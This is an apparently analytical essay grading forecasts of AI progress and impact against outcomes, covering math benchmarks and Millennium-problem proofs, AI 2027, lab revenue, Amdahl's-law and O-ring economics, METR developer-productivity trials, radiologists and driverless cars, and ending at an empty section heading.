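The panel's capability forecasts have mostly been too low. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel, forecasting 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but scores still rose years earlier than Todd expected.

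Experts also underestimated progress on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The result looks less dramatic in light of a reader's comment below that post. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

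In spring 2026 panelists forecast METR's time horizon at a stricter threshold, 80% success instead of 50%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that on 8 May METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The measured figure had doubled in less than three weeks, and forecasters had expected that to take more than eight months. This is weak evidence of the underlying speed of progress, since a published record jumps whenever someone tests a much better model. But there was still the rest of the year for further gains.

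### Mathematics in 2026

The panel's 60% forecast for AI solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 came from its second survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave about a 20% chance of this happening by 2030, and superforecasters gave almost the same figure. Experts' forecasts for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

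A year later, on 8 September, OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which shows that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution breaks down, in finite time. The company had set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium problems only a week earlier, using up to 10,000 AI agents at once. OpenAI's researchers had access to the model and still did not foresee the result a week ahead. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

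The panel's question will take longer to resolve officially. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, told the Forecasting Research Institute that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, the process took seven years from publication. Mayland gave a probability of 2% for 2027, largely because of the waiting period, and gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

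The 20% for 2030 was therefore partly a forecast of whether Clay's committee would recognise a solution in time. A panelist who saw a 30% chance that AI would solve a problem in time, and a two-thirds chance that Clay would then recognise the solution before the deadline, should have answered 20%. Reading the 20% as the chance of a proof makes the panel look more pessimistic about AI than it was. Correcting for this probably doesn't make the forecast accurate, because few panelists can have expected a proof within 13 months.

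*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) links the much-repeated forecast of 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis to a Metaculus question about when the hypothesis will be resolved, for which a human proof would also have counted. It is easy to confuse this with the site's question about an AI operating independently, because the median there was also 2035 for a time. In November 2025, a Metaculus question about all six remaining problems had 21 forecasters and put Riemann in December 2059. The 2035 estimate was a real forecast, but it came from one of several small groups of forecasters whose estimates differed by decades.

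One larger crowd did better. In January 2025, 182 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* gave a combined estimate of 58%. That is hard to reconcile with another Metaculus question, on which 61 forecasters later gave a median date of September 2031 for the next solution. Some individuals also came close. Mayland recalled that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A competitor produced a proof about 20 months later. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with a similar forecast in July 2025, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

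The autumn also offers a rare look at how forecasters respond to a milestone. Their forecasts after Navier–Stokes were too cautious, whereas they should have been too bold if a famous success made people expect too much of the next few months. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved, and the median forecast for Riemann was 2035. After Riemann, the odds on P versus NP jumped. Mowshowitz reported on 25 November that the market also put 16% on a verified resolution within the remaining 37 days of the year, which he considered too high. That forecast can be scored on 1 January 2027.

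### What people expect the proofs to lead to

All these forecasts are about further milestones. Predictions about consequences are vaguer, but some are worth recording now, before their outcomes are known.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, made the boldest forecast with a rough date. On 22 November he wrote that the year's mathematics suggested the best AI systems would "very soon", meaning within months, be good enough at AI research to start a spiral of self-improvement. He reasons that mathematics and AI research draw on much the same abilities. If "months" means less than a year, the deadline is November 2027. Scoring the forecast will require some agreement on what counts as starting such a spiral. Häggström gave no probability for the intelligence explosion that might follow. Yudkowsky's warning rests on the same link between proofs and AI research but has no deadline.

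Williams described two possibilities without choosing between them. The proof may be an early sign of faster AI progress in the coming months, since improving a model involves similar mathematical optimisation. Or the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and the same systems could prove great theorems but still struggle to plan a wedding. We can check the first possibility against capability trends in 2027 and the second against how well AI does ordinary work.

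An older prediction was purely about what would follow if AI reached a milestone. In 2024, a journalist asked a group of number theorists whether they cared if a human or an AI solved the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT replied that if an AI did, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems", according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. An AI has now proved the hypothesis, and two weeks later the world looks much as it did before. Sutherland's remark was offhand, and it would be unfair to score it like a panel forecast, but it shows how people pictured a world in which such a proof existed.

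### Tests and effects in one survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked readers to forecast both AI's test results and its wider effects for the end of that year. The same 421 people answered both parts, so the survey comes close to the evidence needed to answer the main question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

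| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
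| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The starting scores for RE-Bench, SWE-bench and FrontierMath include results from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was under way, so some early respondents based their forecasts on lower scores.

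The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. On average, the four forecasts in percentages were about 6.5 points below the outcomes. The worst miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was too low. Many respondents who explained their answers hadn't extended the existing trend, or had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The SWE-bench forecast was too high. Respondents reasoned sensibly that companies trained hard for that test and that scores usually rise quickly through the middle of the range, but progress stalled at around 81%.

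On the two questions about effects, respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated the rise in public concern. Revenue was almost twice the forecast. Public concern rose by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with a forecast of about 1.6. Some of those who gave the highest figures expected job losses and safety fears to push AI up the list of national worries within the year. Epoch AI suspects that most people just chose a small round number, so the size of the error may not mean much. The direction is still informative, because these respondents expected the rest of the country to start sharing their concerns, and in 2025 it mostly didn't.

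Another set of questions was closer to forecasting capability than effects. It asked about OpenAI's ratings of how far its models could contribute to various kinds of severe harm. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise during the year, 65% for the models' autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three rose. Respondents had also doubted that a model would give real help to someone with only basic training in biology, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5.2 probably could. The ratings are OpenAI's judgement of what its models make possible, not a count of attacks, so underestimating them isn't the same as underestimating harm.

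### Scenarios graded by their authors

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company from the first clumsy AI agents to superintelligence at the end of 2027. In February 2026 they checked the part that covered 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They expressed each result as a percentage of the scenario's pace, and put the overall pace at about 65%.

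In the scenario, takeoff begins with the full automation of coding about 21 months after publication and ends with superintelligence at about 33 months. At 65% of the pace, those points would come after 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, in late 2027 and mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

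The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The 65% comes from averaging by category, a reasonable choice intended to keep computing power from dominating. A simple mean of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, so the 65% is accurate only to within perhaps ten or twenty points.

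The average hides differences between categories. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. The authors expected the best SWE-bench score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the authors' model, or 66% when compared with the graph they first published, which contained an error.

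The lowest score was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. A grader, replying on the blog Second Thoughts, put it at 17% and said it was so low mainly because the AI Futures Project had changed its mind about the starting point. When the project wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The project later told readers that its estimate of uplift for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. By its own later estimate, then, it had overrated how useful existing systems already were. This is an error in conditional impact, because the project knew the systems' test scores and still expected too much practical benefit from them. It also says its estimates of uplift remain very uncertain, so the size of the error is uncertain too.

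The project later raised its overall figure to about 75% as of July 2026, and Todd gives a range of 70–90%. Revenue has moved further ahead. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. He also points out that the scenario described the course its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. So falling behind the scenario doesn't show that they were too optimistic on balance.

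Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, covered five years and shows a clearer contrast between forecasts about technology and forecasts about society. Nardo (2026) reviewed its claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would learn to reason in written notes and then become agents, and he was roughly right about the cost of training and the revenue that would pay for it. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that changed people's political opinions, and an internet split into ideological camps. He has since said that he was mostly wrong about the propaganda and probably wrong about the persuasion, and the split did not happen. Most of these social errors were overestimates. Nardo finds a similar divide in *AI 2027*, which predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

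The accuracy of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* depends partly on when it is graded. After two years, investment had exceeded his projections and growth in computing power had roughly matched them. He was wrong that open models would fade, since by mid-2026 the best Chinese ones trailed the leading American systems by only three to six months. His predictions of human-level AI by 2027 and a US government project soon after are still unresolved. He also sketched AI revenue reaching an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. This looked like one of the essay's clearest failures in March 2026, when the most generous count was about $60 billion. By July, on Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, though the forecast still failed if it meant revenue at a single company.

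### What revenue measures

Lab revenue is the clearest case of forecasters expecting too little impact, but some of them may have misread the question. The AI Digest figure was for annualised revenue, which scales up roughly the latest month's revenue to a full year. In a fast-growing business, that is far more than the year's actual sales. Epoch AI estimates that the companies started 2025 at about $6.4 billion in annualised revenue. If they grew steadily to $30.4 billion by the end of the year, their total sales for the year were (30.4 − 6.4) ÷ ln(30.4 ÷ 6.4), or about $15.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, which would be nearly correct if respondents thought the question asked for the year's total.

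Epoch AI doubts this explanation. Of the 33 respondents who gave reasons, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two clearly meant the year's total, but the other 22 were ambiguous. Lifland adds that the survey supplied an annualised starting figure, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have given an annualised forecast even if they misread the question. Misreading probably accounts for some of the gap but not most of it.

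The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for December was about 1.36 times higher. The median respondent expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the stated figure, but it grew to 4.75 times the corrected one. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 1.9, which is about 1.36 from the outdated starting figure multiplied by 1.4 from unexpected growth. Only the second factor is evidence that respondents underestimated demand.

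Two other forecasts were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed that by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low for September. Todd's own forecast will be tested soon. His median for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he thinks this may prove too high.

When revenue grows this fast, a forecast can be far off in size but only slightly off in timing. At the 2025 rate, revenue doubles in a little over five months, so an error of a factor of two amounts to less than half a year and need not reflect a failure to understand the technology. The AI Digest median would have been correct if the deadline had been about five months earlier, and going from $60 billion to $100 billion takes about four months.

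Revenue is also a narrow measure of impact because it records what customers pay, not what they gain. A company may pay for a trial it later abandons, and someone with a free account may benefit a great deal without adding any revenue. Spending over these two years far exceeded forecasts, but Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

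Revenue also can't be tied to any one milestone. Companies earned it from a long series of new models, products and price changes, most of which nobody would call historic. None of these forecasters predicted what a particular medal or proof would add to sales. The underestimates are therefore evidence on the companion question, about the combined effect of many smaller advances, and provide very little evidence on whether people overrate single events.

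In a remark quoted by Epoch AI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models are becoming more impressive on the schedule predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". The first half fits the benchmark results well, except in mathematics, where progress was even faster. Whether the second half holds depends on how usefulness is measured. It fits the findings on uplift in AI research and the employment figures, which show little change. It does not fit revenue, which grew faster than either camp expected, as Epoch AI acknowledges. One possible explanation is that customers will pay for partial help long before AI can take over whole jobs, in which case Patel's remark is right about AI replacing workers but not about sales of AI tools.

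### Whose forecasts these are

The AI Digest respondents were not typical. Most came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73% with some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

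Epoch AI argues that the bias makes the revenue result more striking, because if people this enthusiastic expected too little, almost everyone else presumably expected even less. That is plausible, but someone who thinks AI will soon transform the world may have given little thought to this year's subscription sales. Within the sample, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate overall than the others. The superforecasters' low revenue forecast is better evidence that the error goes beyond enthusiasts, because superforecasters weren't selected for their interest in AI.

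The overestimate of public concern is harder to generalise, because people who already worry about AI are likely to overestimate how soon others will start to. Pollsters or politicians might have done much better.

Forecasters who publish their own predictions have a more mixed record. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. As with Kahn and Wiener's list, readers can learn little from this record about what the authors failed to foresee. Todd thinks heads of AI companies have been only slightly too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

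Famous predictions do worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public claims about AI. It had settled five by September 2026, and only one, the prediction of an olympiad gold medal, had come true. Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed. The other three failed predictions were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

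## From a passed test to usable work

Before each of the failed predictions about radiologists, programmers and AI agents, AI systems had scored well on tests that resembled the work, and people expected them to take over the work itself soon afterwards.

A test task usually comes with everything needed to solve it, and a computer or an answer key can check the result in seconds. Few jobs are like that. A programmer who fixes a fault in a ten-year-old system has to know why colleagues built it that way, and often nobody wrote this down. The fix has to fit with whatever other people are changing that week and pass review, and somebody has to take responsibility if it breaks something.

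*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) presents preliminary evidence of this gap. AI agents working alone could often write the core of a software change correctly, but they typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so the work wasn't ready to use.

Rare failures also matter much more in regular use than on a test. Suppose a driverless car gets stuck once every 10,000 miles on average. It has about a 99% chance of finishing a 100-mile demonstration without getting stuck. A fleet of these cars that drives two million miles a week would get stuck about 200 times, and someone would have to deal with it each time.

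### The slowest step

Even if AI does part of a job perfectly, the rest of the job limits the gain. Computer scientists know the calculation as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the working time by a factor *s*, and everything else takes as long as before, then output per hour changes by a factor of

**1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

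The table applies this to a job that used to take 100 hours, with AI making part of it ten times faster.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Hours the job now takes | Output per hour, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82 | 1.22 times |
| 30% | 73 | 1.37 times |
| 50% | 55 | 1.82 times |
| 80% | 28 | 3.57 times |
| 90% | 19 | 5.26 times |

If AI does a task ten times faster but the task takes up only 20% of a job, output rises by 22%, which may be much less than someone who sees the speedup expects. Even if AI did the task instantly, output would rise by only 25%. Further records on a test that AI already passes therefore add very little to output.

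Each additional tenth of the job that AI covers raises output by a larger percentage than the last. Going from 20% to 30% cuts the total from 82 hours to 73, which raises output by 12%. Going from 80% to 90% also saves nine hours, but it cuts the total from 28 hours to 19, which raises output by 47%. A forecaster who concluded from the early results that each tenth adds about 11% of the original output would expect output to roughly double at 90%, when it would actually rise to more than five times its original level.

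So early milestones can have less impact than expected, and later ones more, even if AI improves at a steady pace. This resembles Amara's law, but we can't use the formula to predict when the larger impact would come. It could be decades away if the last tasks are the hardest to automate.

The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking what AI produces. Suppose AI does 20 hours of a 100-hour job in two hours, but a person then spends 25 hours reviewing and repairing that work. The job now takes 107 hours, seven more than it would without AI.

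### Weak links and O-rings

Economists have recently applied similar reasoning to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the limiting tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. They estimate that machines' productivity on a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. With a gap of 3% a year, machines' productivity relative to people's takes about 24 years to double, so much of the benefit may come long after a machine first does the task.

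Jones and Tonetti attribute around half of past economic growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), but they are much more restrained about the near future. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from their paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Their paper is preliminary, and these numbers may change. Coey thinks the expectations of economists and AI companies differ so much largely because economists take weak links more seriously.

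*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a weak link. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only once machines can do the vast majority of such tasks, so the large gains come later.

Harm may come sooner than rapid growth. Jones points out that damaging a single link can be very harmful, so someone with an AI that is superhuman only at software could do great damage by hacking the financial system. The weak-links argument therefore gives much more reason to discount promises of rapid growth than to discount warnings such as Yudkowsky's.

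Another version of the idea is the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer proposed in 1993 that in some kinds of production the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one task done badly ruins the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. If a job has ten tasks and each goes right 95% of the time, the whole job goes right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per task, it goes right 90% of the time, so a four-point improvement on a test could make an unusable system usable.

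In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that workers change what they do when a machine takes over some of their tasks. A person with ten hours for ten tasks can give each one an hour. If a machine takes over five of them, the person can spend two hours on each of the others and do them better. The remaining tasks become more valuable, and the worker's income can rise. Common indices of a job's "exposure" to AI add up its automatable tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that these indices overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another.

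Their model also predicts that firms will automate in jumps, because automating one task changes whether it is worthwhile to automate the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order of the tasks matters too. Suppose AI can do three of the six steps in a job. If the three are consecutive, a person can hand them over together and check the result once. But if they alternate with human steps, the person has to hand over and check three times, and may prefer to do everything by hand. In the paper's data, AI did less of the work in jobs where the steps suited to AI were scattered.

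The same gain on a benchmark could therefore transform one job and leave another unchanged. These models explain why an impact might be small or late, but they are also consistent with a large and sudden one, so finding out which is happening requires measuring people at work.

### METR's randomised trial

For a study in the first half of 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. One programmer, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

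The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. They forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on the task. Because they defined the tasks beforehand, AI couldn't make them look more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

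Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. The table converts all results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Measured result | 119 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |

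AI made the developers 19% slower. Every group had predicted a speed-up, and the experts' predictions were further off than the developers'. After the trial, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

They misjudged how AI would affect their speed, but they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

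Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI also lacked their unwritten knowledge of the projects, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the developers' optimism about AI, which presumably kept them using it where it didn't help. The samples were too small to establish how much each cause contributed.

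Few forecasts of AI's practical effect have been tested so directly, and all of these were too high. But they all concerned a single result, and the setting was hard for AI because the developers knew their large and demanding projects very well. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with big speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Developers who won't work without AI

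METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Reporting on more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In the first trial, the interval ran from 2% to 39% more time.

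METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saved the most time.

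The remaining tasks had other problems. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others did something else while their agents ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tests how much the missing data could distort the result through selection. It raises the overall speed-up from about 6% to about 20% by using values that deliberately lean towards a large effect. The author did not offer 20% as a best guess.

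If the returning developers' 18% speed-up is roughly right, their original forecast of 24% was wrong for early 2025 but fairly close for the months that followed. Their error would then be mostly about when the speed-up would arrive. The data are too weak to establish this, since the interval includes the possibility of no speed-up.

### Newer estimates of uplift

As it gets harder to find people who will work without AI, researchers have turned to easier ways of measuring uplift. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven METR staff, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff actually spent gave time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13.

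Such figures overstate the gain in productivity. Epoch AI, which adapted the method to study contributors to OpenAI's Codex software, notes that some of the code would have been too expensive to write by hand. A programmer might use AI to build a chart in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, but this saves nearly a week of work only if someone would have built the chart without AI.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI. Respondents put this multiple at 1.3 for March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

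March 2025 fell in the middle of the first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The survey covered different people and many kinds of work, so both results could be true. But there are other reasons to doubt the survey. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and its own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of the seven, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

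Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else. If every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then under the slowest-step formula research can speed up by at most a factor of two, however fast the coding becomes.

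Under that assumption, the other work would also have limited the rise in code output to twofold at most, but code output rose eightfold. So either researchers can benefit somewhat from extra code without doing more of everything else, or much of the new code is worth little.

Kwa mainly pursues the first possibility. In a standard economic model where researchers can partly substitute one kind of work for another, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result stays close to 2.8 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work.

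The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers who did some tasks with AI allowed and others without it wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the modelling. The estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 if Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before and AI helps less with the most important code.

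AI research also needs computing power, so even this gain wouldn't speed it up by the same factor. Kwa cites a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output speeds up research overall by a factor of 1.77. That fits with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress. An eightfold rise in the amount of code can therefore mean less than a doubling in the speed of research, and most forecasts about AI improving itself depend on that speed.

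### Image recognition and radiologists

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students won ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, with a neural network that made far fewer errors than its rivals. By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors than a trained person on the same test. In November 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, but said it might take ten, and both deadlines have now passed.

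Test results soon seemed to prove him right. In 2017, Stanford researchers reported that their program CheXNet had beaten the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on a set of 420 chest X-rays.

Demand for radiologists kept growing. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reported that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that unfilled jobs were also at record levels. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Steve Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), in the New York Times, reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

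By 2025 the US regulator had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but in a 2024 survey only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. Mousa says this is because most models look for a few common conditions and often do worse in a new hospital than on the test. Regulators and insurers have also been reluctant to let the models work without a doctor. And one study that Mousa cites found that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, including talking to patients and colleagues. By the slowest-step formula, a perfect and instant image reader would then raise a radiologist's output by 56% at most, and hospitals that are short of radiologists could easily use the extra capacity.

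Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. That is a fair defence of the forecast about capability, but the advice to stop training radiologists was about employment. A new radiologist in the United States needs at least five years of training after medical school, so the advice made sense only if job losses would follow almost as soon as the software was good enough.

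### Driverless cars

In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a van drive itself along an autobahn at about 90 kilometres an hour. Almost three decades later, much of the car industry expected driverless cars to be in general use by about 2020. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. Its partner in the project shut down in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in a small number of cars, each with an employee inside.

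Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has come much closer to its promises. In 2018 it announced up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar in the first two years of production, starting in 2020, and said they could provide about a million trips a day. In November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is a little over 70,000 a day, or about 7% of the announced million, about four years after the planned date. Because the announcement said "up to" 20,000 cars, the million is an upper limit and not a fair median forecast. Weekly rides have doubled since the spring of 2025.

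Waymo's cars also seem to be safer than human drivers. Fortune reported that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than among comparable drivers. Even so, on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, Carscoops reported.

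A single rare failure can set back deployment. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and a little over a year later General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions, which he has graded every New Year since. He argues that having an idea is easy, making it work is hard, and deploying it at scale is harder still. He divided his forecast for driverless cars into stages and gave most stages a date before which they would not happen.

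| Stage | Brooks: no earlier than | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Cruise began charging for night-time rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
| Limited services of this kind in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Deadline not yet reached |
| Driverless taxis between any two places within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 |

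Brooks was right about the limited service when carmakers were promising much more by the same date. He was probably about eight years too cautious about the general service, although a strict grader could disagree because passengers sometimes have to walk a short way to the car.

Brooks's predictions, unlike those in the old lists of inventions, can fail only by being too cautious, so he could make them safer by choosing later dates. His successes therefore support his view that deployment is slow, but they can't show that he estimated the delay correctly. His likely miss on the general taxi service suggests that someone who has learned to discount demonstrations can discount them too much.

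### Research tasks at OpenAI

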